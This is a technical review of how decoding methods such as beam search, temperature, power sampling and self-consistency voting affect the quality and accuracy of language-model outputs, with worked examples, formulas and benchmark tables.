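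Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 online workers to rate 100 continuations of real text, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, and then fell. They call this decline the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while a far more probable one, at −14, soon began to copy the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than the turning point, so plain sampling rarely produces text in this range.

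### The mode as an untypical text

One explanation is that the most probable outcome in a spread-out distribution is unlike nearly everything else in it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 100 flips is all heads. That run is 11 million times as probable as any particular run with exactly 60 heads, but all the runs with exactly 60 heads together have about 8% of the probability.

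Information theory gives a way to say how untypical the run of heads is. The information content of an outcome is

$$I(y) = -\log_2 p(y),$$

which is larger for less probable outcomes. Each head carries 0.74 bits and each tail 1.32. A run with exactly 60 heads carries 97 bits, which is also the average over all runs, known as the entropy. The run of 100 heads carries only 74 bits. Most runs are within 3 bits of the average, so a run 23 bits below it practically never occurs.

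Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the same is true of translation. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from models translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text like the training data, the distinct samples covered 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, where the models were much less certain, the samples covered less than 1%. The output of beam search was among the samples for fewer than one in ten of those test sentences. The empty string never appeared for most sentences, and where it did, it appeared about once per 1,000 samples.

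The samples also had roughly the right lengths, while beam search outputs were usually too short. So the most probable translation can be too short even when most of the model's probability is on translations of about the right length. Eikema and Aziz attribute the problem to searching for the most probable translation. That search makes sense when only an exact match counts, as with a date, but a translation can be good without matching any particular reference.

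In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that text seems human when its information content is close to the model's entropy. They tested this by having people rate stories and news summaries from several decoders. Stories within one standard deviation of the model's entropy received higher ratings on average than stories outside that range. The worst-rated stories tended to be too probable, and therefore carried too little information. Meister and colleagues note that the formal theory of typical sets does not strictly apply to language models, and their evidence is correlational.

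However, an untypical text can also be better than a typical one. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a perfect model of 100-word stories whose writers have a one in ten chance of misspelling each word. A typical sample contains about ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Real samples have a similar weakness. In Eikema and Aziz's experiments, single samples never scored higher on average than the beam search output, and for English to German they scored up to 14 points lower on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. Being untypical explains how the mode can differ so much from the samples, but not why it is so often empty rather than a plain but accurate translation.

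### A few blanks among many good outputs

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a small amount of bad training data is enough to make a model's most probable output a bad one. Suppose 1% of the translations of a sentence in the training data are blank, and 1,000 good translations share the other 99% equally. Each good translation has a probability of 0.099%, so the blank is about ten times as probable as any of them. A model that fits these data perfectly returns a blank in only 1 of 100 samples on average, but a decoder that finds the most probable translation always returns the blank.

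In general, if *N* good outputs are equally likely, a single bad output becomes the mode when its share of the data, ε, satisfies

$$\varepsilon > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 1,000 good outputs, the threshold for ε is just under 0.1%. The threshold falls quickly as texts get longer, because the number of good ways to write them grows exponentially. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, even one blank in a trillion would be far more than enough to make the blank the most probable output. Copies of the input can cause the same problem, since there is only one way to copy a given text.

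If this is right, empty modes should be most common where there are many good outputs, even if the empty string is no more probable there. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in a Chinese-to-English model, whose mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences. Empty modes were more common for longer sentences, even though the empty string was less probable, because the probability of any single good translation fell faster with length.

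If the argument is right, the most probable outputs other than blank ones should be good text. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. For both translations and short stories, these outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant once the length allowed a full sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier found, similarly, that exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly better than the 37.0 for beam search with a beam size of 10. They could do this for only about half of their sentences because the restricted search is slow.

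These results count against the view that probable text is bad simply because it is untypical. If that were the only problem, removing the blank output should have exposed another bad one. The evidence is weaker for long texts, where exact search takes too much computation and the mode should be furthest from a typical sample. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but examines what makes the mode bad and whether searching for probable text can still be useful.

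### Errors in the model and the bias towards short outputs

The most probable text can also be bad because the model's probabilities don't match its data. Even if the training text contains no empty examples, the model still gives the empty string some probability, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never produces exactly zero. Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes this worse by taking a little probability from the correct token and dividing it equally among all the others.

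For example, suppose a developer redistributes 10% of the probability in this way over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The stop token then has a probability of about 3 in a million at the first step, which is also the probability of an empty translation. A 30-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 60% has a total probability of about 2 in 10 million. The empty translation is therefore about 14 times as probable, even though the training data contains no empty translations.

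Length accounts for most of the collapse in translation quality. When *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* added a tuned reward for each word, translations found with a beam of 1,000 regained 22 BLEU points. Banning only the empty string helps much less. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. A bias towards stopping early explains this more easily than empty translations in the training data do, although truncated translations in the data could have the same effect.

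Length cannot fully explain why highly probable text can be poor, since repetitive text is often long. When Zhang and colleagues made every continuation exactly 30 tokens long, ratings still fell at the highest probabilities. Meister and colleagues found the same trends after dividing information content by length.

In Holtzman and colleagues' data, 0.22% of plain samples were repetitive, close to the human rate of 0.28%. The model thus seems to have learned roughly how rare repetitive loops are. A search for probable text finds them anyway, because each token in a loop is highly probable once the loop has begun. The comparison with human text is not conclusive, since incoherence in the samples may also break up loops that would otherwise have continued.

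These explanations are compatible. The more good outputs there are, the less probability a bad string needs to become the mode, and that probability can come from either bad data or an error in the model. There is direct evidence that the data matter for copying. Myle Ott and others (2018) made search failures more common by adding training examples in which the "translation" was a copy of the source. They also avoided the drop in quality by training on a much smaller set of carefully checked examples. Better models can help too. Stahlberg and Byrne's base model had empty modes for 51.8% of sentences, compared with 25.8% for a larger and more carefully optimised one. Neither remedy is certain to work for long texts, because Yoshida and colleagues' calculation shows that a tiny remaining fault is enough to make a bad string the mode.

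### Why a narrow beam works

Searching for the mode with a narrow beam can produce good text even when the mode itself is bad. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) gives an explanation from psycholinguistics. People tend to spread information evenly over a sentence, and a narrow beam favours text that does the same. This is plausible because beam search drops a partial string as soon as its rank is too low, even if every later token would be almost certain, so a string with one very surprising token rarely survives. The empty translation is an extreme case, because it consists of a single stop token in a place where stopping is unlikely. In the "Il pleut" example, the beam of 2 returned a real translation only because it discarded the stop token at the first step.

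A wider beam keeps strings with unlikely beginnings long enough for them to rank above other candidates once their highly probable continuations are added. Eikema and Aziz cite a 2019 study by Eldan Cohen and Christopher Beck, who found that translations from wide beams often had an unlikely beginning followed by an almost predetermined ending.

On this account, beam search does well because it is bad at finding the mode and its errors favour strings without very surprising tokens, and avoiding such tokens is a better goal than maximizing probability. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that sequence probability does not fully capture text quality. When they paired texts with equal sequence probabilities, one from plain sampling and one from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, raters preferred the low-temperature texts. A decoder that sampled probable strings and rejected everything above the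 turning point did worse than all the others they tested, partly because a single cut-off does not suit every prompt.

The best amount of search also depends on the task. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) compared decoders on translation, summarisation, dialogue, stories and free text. High-probability outputs did well in translation but badly in stories. Wiher et al. question whether the trade-off between probability and quality is one phenomenon or several related ones.

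### What remains in larger and tuned models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. The model's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them, so the problem persisted in a model much larger than the early translation systems. The rate was lower for two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), probably because their tuning data always contained full responses.

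Fine-tuning did not remove the other bad modes. Alpaca's most probable response to 46 of the instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. These models are from 2023, so the percentages are not estimates for today's chatbots. The threshold formula still applies to any model that spreads its probability over many good responses. Most users never see a model's most probable response, because developers usually generate open-ended text by sampling.

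Nearly all of this evidence concerns the quality of the text, not its truth. BLEU measures overlap with a reference, and Zhang and colleagues' raters judged whether a text seemed human or like gibberish. An empty translation is useless but makes no false claim, and a loop may repeat a true sentence. Sampling can also produce more fabrications than a search for probable text. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a report about stranded whales, beam search repeatedly produced the claim that strandings had risen by more than 50%, while plain sampling produced a fictitious mass migration of an animal called the "umidauda".

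Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability means "typical, not correct", where "typical" means common in human writing. A decoder that never produced empty or repetitive text could therefore still return a common falsehood.

The mode is least often empty for questions with one short answer. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact. When there are only a few acceptable replies, an empty reply would need a large share of the probability to be the mode. In Alpaca and Guanaco, too, the requests with empty modes tended to be more open-ended.

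## Whether more probable outputs are more often correct

An exhaustive search for a model's most probable text often returns an empty string, but few developers search exhaustively. Most only make a model somewhat more likely to produce text that already has a high probability, hoping that its answers will be correct more often. Since late 2025, researchers have measured the effect on mathematics, programming and science questions, which a program can grade. The gains in accuracy are clearest in mathematics and less reliable elsewhere.

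### The power distribution and low temperature

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to an arithmetic problem a probability of 0.3 and gives seven wrong answers 0.1 each. The correct answer is the most probable one, but sampling returns a wrong answer 70% of the time. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) uses this kind of case to motivate sharpening, which shifts probability towards outputs that are already likely under the model.

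A direct way to sharpen is to raise each sequence probability to a power α above 1 and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_\alpha(s \mid x) = \frac{p(s \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

The result is the power distribution. In the example, the correct answer's share rises from 30% to 56% at α = 2 and to 92% at α = 4. As α grows further, all the probability moves to the mode, so α sets the optimisation pressure. Zenn and Geiping show that the power distribution is a compromise between probability and variety. It is the distribution *q* that maximises the average log-probability of the text plus 1/α times the entropy of *q*.

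Whether sharpening helps depends on which strings are most probable. In the village church example, the most probable string gave the date least likely to be correct, so sharpening with α = 4 lowers expected accuracy from 34.5% to 30.2%.

Lowering the temperature also favours probable text. Dividing the logits by τ has the same effect as raising each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so one might expect a temperature of 1/α to sample from the power distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that it does not. To weigh a possible next token *v*, both methods take into account all the complete texts *s* that could follow from choosing it. Low temperature adds up their probabilities and then applies the power, while the power distribution applies the power first:

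$$w_{\text{temp}}(v) = \Big(\sum_{s} p(s)\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad w_{\text{power}}(v) = \sum_{s} p(s)^{\alpha}.$$

This example adapts one of theirs. One possible text begins with A and has a probability of 0.4. Three others begin with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. At α = 2, low temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of (3 × 0.2)² = 0.36, so A comes up 31% of the time. The power distribution gives A the same 0.16 but B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A comes up 57% of the time. With plain sampling, A comes up 40% of the time, so low temperature has made the most probable text less likely.

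Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where a single token can commit the model to an approach. A token may be likely only because many continuations begin with it, each with low probability, while a less likely token leads to one solution that is highly probable once that token is chosen. The argument is reasonable for mathematics, but preferring tokens with one highly probable continuation also favours stopping early, because the stop token leads to exactly one complete text.

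### When sharpening raises accuracy

Let *f* be any feature of a text, such as its length or whether its answer is correct. Zenn and Geiping give a formula for how the average of *f* changes as α rises:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f,\ \log p\big).$$

A small rise in α increases the share of every text whose log-probability is above the current average and reduces the share of every text below it. If texts with more of the feature tend to be more probable, the covariance is positive and the average of *f* rises. For example, if short texts tend to be more probable, sharpening makes the outputs shorter.

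For correctness, *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its average is the accuracy *P*. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite the formula for this case as

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta,$$

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct texts minus that of the wrong ones. In the arithmetic example, δ is log 0.3 − log 0.1, or about 1.1, so the slope at α = 1 is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.23. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 therefore adds about two percentage points.

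δ need not be positive, and its sign can change as α grows. Xiao and colleagues show that δ eventually approaches the gap between the most probable correct text and the most probable wrong one. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and fall later, as it does when two correct texts have a probability of 0.25 each, one wrong text has 0.30, and twenty other wrong texts have 0.01 each.

| α | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
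|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 58% | 49% | 32% | 10% |

At α = 2, the twenty unlikely errors have almost no probability left. Further sharpening mainly shifts probability from the correct texts at 0.25 to the wrong one at 0.30.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such differences in MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. They sampled answers to 20 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, at five values of α from 1 to 16. Of the five problems they plot, accuracy peaked only at α = 16 on one, was already perfect at α = 2 on another, and peaked in between on the other three. Over all 20, accuracy at α = 4 was on average 17 points below accuracy at each problem's best setting. Part of that gap is due to chance, since the best of five noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

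They therefore propose adjusting α for each question, raising it when the more probable answers are also the ones the samples agree on. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for a fixed α of 4. Their method also takes a majority vote over its samples, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gain.

### Power sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for a real model, because that requires a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then scores each version by its probability raised to the power α, corrected for how readily the rewriting step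 produces that version. If the new version scores higher, the sampler keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the new version with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block.

Karan and Du tested this with α = 4 on two Qwen2.5 base models and on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a smaller model with some instruction tuning. They used MATH500, HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). They compared power sampling with training the same models on mathematics problems with known answers, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

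| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
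| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat plain sampling in every case and came close to GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen models. It uses no training and no correct answers, so all of its gains come from information already in the model's probabilities. When Karan and Du gave each model many attempts at the same problem, extra attempts added little after GRPO training, but with power sampling the share of problems solved at least once kept rising until it matched that of plain sampling. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that such evaluations do not test how well power sampling works when a system votes over several samples.

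Much of the gain does not require the power distribution, though. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points. On GPQA, power sampling beats low temperature by seven, three and fourteen questions out of 198 for the three models. The largest lead over GRPO, nearly 60 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is weak evidence of how well power sampling works, because the mathematics training had made that model worse at programming. The two Qwen models also have identical plain-sampling scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

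Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best on MATH500 and that accuracy changed little above 2. They note that maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. Their sampler generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made it up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token. Accuracy was similar or better in most cases.

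Guo and colleagues also found that wrong answers tend to contain more total uncertainty than correct ones. Because they pooled the answers from all three benchmarks, the difference may only reflect how hard the questions were. A decoder chooses among answers to the same question, so probability must track correctness among those answers.

### Between questions and within one question

Zenn and Geiping measured the two relationships separately. They tested 14 models, made up of the base and post-trained versions of seven small models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, each with at most about eight billion parameters. The post-trained versions had received further training after pretraining. The six benchmarks were MATH500, HumanEval, GPQA, MMLU (academic exam questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions, such as those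 about format.

Four of the eight decoding methods change the probabilities one token at a time: low temperature, nucleus sampling, and two others that exclude unlikely tokens. Beam search and best-of-N, with probability as the score, search for the most probable output. The remaining two, scalable power sampling and Power-SMC, approximate the power distribution.

For a given model and decoding method, the correlation between probability and correctness was nearly perfect on MATH500 and weaker but still positive on most other benchmarks. It varied considerably between benchmarks and models but hardly at all between decoding methods. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten groups by probability and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the scatter, so the near-perfect correlation does not mean that probability can reliably classify a single answer.

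IFEval was the exception. For base models, the more probable responses to its prompts followed the instructions less often. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models may have been trained on too little text of this kind, or may struggle to separate responses that obey the formatting rules from equally likely ones that break them. One would expect this result when probability measures how ordinary a text is and the task requires something unusual. For post-trained models, the correlation on IFEval was small but positive.

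Probability also predicted correctness better where the model was more accurate. Across combinations of model, benchmark and method, accuracy correlated with the strength of the probability–correctness correlation, at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. But the results cluster by benchmark, and six benchmarks are too few to show that accuracy itself is the cause.

The relationship between probability and correctness largely disappeared when Zenn and Geiping varied the decoder instead of the question. Within each decoding method, settings that produced more probable text lowered accuracy about as often as they raised it. To compare methods, they used a temperature of 0.25 as the baseline and gave every other method its best setting, chosen after seeing the results. Even with this advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline across benchmarks. The power samplers consistently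 produced more probable text without always improving accuracy, while the token-by-token methods often produced text that was less probable but more correct.

Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and checked whether the more probable ones were more often right. The correlations were centred on zero, with about as many negative as positive. The average correlation was positive only on MATH500. The correlation tended to be stronger for questions that the model usually answered correctly, although the results varied widely.

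By the covariance formula, further sharpening should then raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on about as many others, with a net gain in mathematics. Karan and Du's results on MATH500 fit this, but their equally large gains over low-temperature sampling on HumanEval do not, perhaps because they used different models. Another possible reason is that answers drawn at a temperature of 0.25 are all fairly probable, and a sample with more improbable answers might show a stronger link between probability and correctness.

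Zenn and Geiping limited each answer to 3,072 tokens and switched off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode. With it on, the models often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks. Their findings therefore apply to small models that write short solutions. The link between accuracy and correlation gives some reason to expect probability to be more informative for larger models that reason at length.

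### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that power sampling works because it behaves much like a plain search for probable text, which is a simpler reason than its theory suggests. To follow its target distribution, a Metropolis–Hastings sampler must run for long enough and sometimes accept a less probable text. But the versions it compares can differ by tens of units of log-probability. If a rewrite lowers the log-probability by 10, its score falls by a factor of about 500 million at α = 2, and by the square of that at α = 4. The correction for how readily the rewriting step produces each version does little to offset this at high α. The sampler therefore keeps rewrites that are more probable and rejects nearly all others.

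Power-SMC has a similar problem. It generates many texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and from time to time replaces low-weight texts with copies of the others. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 texts, within 64 tokens the weight was concentrated on the equivalent of about eight of them. By the end, the texts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

If the samplers work by searching for probable text, a cruder search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues ran 16 low-temperature samples in parallel. Every 64 tokens, they kept and copied the four most probable. They also tried ordinary best-of-N, choosing the winner by either its sequence probability or its average log-probability per token. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on MATH500, then on GPQA.

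| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Repeated selection | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Best-of-N, per-token average | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, sequence probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |

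On MATH500, repeated selection came within one point of Power-SMC for all three models. On GPQA, it did worse than low temperature every time, while Power-SMC was at most 1.4 points above or below low temperature. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH500, choosing the answer with the highest sequence probability was no better than using a low temperature, but choosing by the per-token average added four points, probably because sequence probability is biased towards shorter solutions.

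These comparisons do not show whether the power distribution would be a good target if a sampler could reach it, so Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned the models to match it at α = 4, using log-probability as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best scores in the study. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached only 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into answers that were far too short, and the paper reports no score for it.

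They conclude that faithful sharpening helps only when the model already suits the task, and that the samplers avoid the collapse because they never reach their target. Karan and Du's answer lengths fit this account. The power distribution favours short texts, yet power sampling produced longer answers to MATH500 than plain sampling did, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600. The conclusion about suitability is tentative because it rests on only three models, and the training method may have contributed to the collapse. But a bias towards stopping early also often made the most probable translation an empty one.

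Milder sharpening may avoid the problem. *Sharpen Without Search* also trains models towards the power distribution and reports gains of up to 23.0 points on MATH500 over the untrained model at the same temperature. It estimates that training sharpened the models by an exponent of only 1.19 to 2.02. Talwar and colleagues similarly found that training at α = 1.5 increased the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at least once in many attempts, whereas stronger sharpening reduced it.

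### Greedy decoding and sampling on factual questions

When an answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer. Probability is not split among different wordings, and length has no effect. Greedy decoding should then be the most accurate choice as long as the most probable answer is right more often than the alternatives.

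The evidence on factual questions mostly suggests that more probable outputs are more often correct. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model answered 73.2% of MMLU questions correctly with greedy decoding and between 68.8% and 71.8% with two kinds of sampling. Greedy decoding also beat nucleus sampling for all four models tested on POPE, which asks whether a given object appears in an image. One of them, MiniGPT-4, was 16.2% less accurate with nucleus sampling.

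In other cases, the temperature makes almost no difference. *MemoReason* (2026) tests whether models reason better about real facts than about invented ones. On the factual questions, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 69.7% at a temperature of 0 and 69.4% at 0.5, a difference well within the margin of error. A model that gives nearly all the probability to one answer would produce this result. If its most probable answer has a probability of 95% and is right 70% of the time, greedy decoding scores 70%, and sampling scores at least 66.5% on average.

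On tasks that need several steps of reasoning, greedy decoding is sometimes more accurate than sampling and sometimes less. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.7% of the mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On a test of logical reasoning, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored slightly higher with sampling (97.2%) than with greedy decoding (95.0%).

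Xiao and colleagues report a larger loss from low temperature. It reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, from 49.2% to 41.2% on MATH500 and from 33.3% to 30.3% on GPQA. Karan and Du found that GRPO moves a model's answers into the region where the base model assigns the highest probability, so further sharpening could have little effect. That would explain why a low temperature did not help this model, but not why it lowered accuracy on MATH500 by eight points.

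## Adding up probability over different wordings and lines of reasoning

Sharpening compares whole texts, but someone who asks a question usually wants only the final answer. As the village church example showed, the most probable text may not contain the most probable answer.

### When the likeliest text has the wrong answer

Suppose a model has four main ways to work through a problem. Three lines of reasoning, with a probability of 0.2 each, reach the right answer. A fourth, with a probability of 0.3, reaches a wrong one. The remaining 0.1 is spread over many other texts with other answers. The right answer has a probability of 0.6 in total, but the most probable text gives the wrong answer.

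Sharpening can therefore reverse the order of the two answers. In the power distribution, which raises each sequence probability to a power α, a power of 4 gives each correct line a weight of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 and the wrong line 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. The wrong line now has about 63% of the combined weight of the four. The lead changes where the two sides are equal:

$$3 \times 0.2^{\alpha} = 0.3^{\alpha}, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha = \frac{\log 3}{\log 1.5} \approx 2.7.$$

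With more ways to reach the right answer, the lead would survive a higher power.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the texts that give the same answer. No real system can list all those texts, so practical methods estimate the sum or avoid computing it.

### Competing wordings in multiple choice

A multiple-choice test lists only one wording of each option, so a model may lose marks if it prefers another, such as "bathtub" instead of "whirlpool bath". In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by the probability it has without the question:

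$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

Here *x* is the question and *x*<sub>domain</sub> is a short generic prompt such as "the answer is:". Suppose the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and the probability of "puddle" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. "Puddle" is still ten times as probable, but "whirlpool bath" scores higher because the question made it 100 times as probable as before, compared with ten times for "puddle".

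With the largest GPT-3 model, this score raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* points out that the ratio is not guaranteed to pick the same option as the sum. The ratio also lowers the score of any option that would be a plausible answer to many other questions, even when it is the right answer to this one.

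A simpler remedy is to list the options in the prompt, so that the model is less likely to use other wordings. When the prompt also contained two solved examples, competition between wordings could have changed the choices of instruction-tuned models in at most 5% of cases. For some base models, though, listing the options lowered accuracy, so this competition was not what limited their accuracy.

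Wording can still distort comparisons between models. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same 120 billion tokens of text, machine-translated for the Spanish models. At three billion parameters, the English model scored 3.8 points higher on MMLU. The gap fell to 0.5 points when they had another model write up to five paraphrases of every answer option and scored each option by its most probable wording.

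They also found that rewording only the correct options raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter English model on ARC-Easy by about 8%. That figure overstates how much knowledge the standard test misses, because choosing the best of several wordings would help any option. When they did the same for all the options, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%.

Janeiro and colleagues use the best wording instead of the sum because they want to know whether a model has learned a fact in any form. Choosing an answer by its best wording has the same weakness as choosing the mode. In the village church example, it would select the date least likely to be correct.

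### Self-consistency

For longer reasoning, a vote can replace the sum. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples *N* lines of reasoning, extracts the final answer *a<sub>i</sub>* from each, and returns the most common one:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

The term **1**[*a<sub>i</sub>* = *a*] is 1 if the sample gives answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The method doesn't require calculating any probabilities, because plain sampling produces each answer roughly in proportion to its answer probability. In the opening example, one sample is right 60% of the time, a vote among five samples about 77%, and a vote among forty about 98%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

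The right answer can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If it has a probability of 0.3 and no wrong answer has more than 0.1, a large enough vote almost always picks it. But if a wrong answer is the most common one, a larger vote picks that wrong answer more reliably. Taking more samples therefore optimises harder for answer probability, which improves accuracy on some questions and reduces it on others. The steady rise in accuracy with *N* that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes happens only when the right answer is the most common one on enough of the questions.

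On hard questions, the correct answer often doesn't get the most votes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared voting with single samples for two small models on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Three signals that need little compute failed to identify which questions to skip voting on.

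Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Suppose a model's samples are right 60% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on two others, where most samples agree on the same wrong answer. Voting over many samples gets the first question right and the other two wrong, so average accuracy rises from 27% to 33%. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), which tested models of up to one billion parameters, recommends reporting how often voting does harm, which the average hides.

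Newer models seem to gain less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It attributes the falls to noise on problems the model had already solved. That is doubtful, because extra samples should make the vote more reliable when the right answer is the most probable one. Chance, or questions on which a wrong answer is the most probable, would explain the falls better.

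Strong models also make fewer errors for voting to correct. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models that Althoubi tested and by 3.5 points for the four others. The error rate fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, about a quarter.

### Voting after sharpening

Sharpening often makes each sample more likely to be right, but it can at the same time make a vote over the samples more likely to be wrong. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the right answer with probability 0.12 each, one leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.20, and 44 other wrong answers have probability 0.01 each. At α = 3, those 44 answers almost vanish. The right answer's share rises from 36% to 39%, but the leading wrong answer's share rises from 20% to 60%, so that answer wins the vote.

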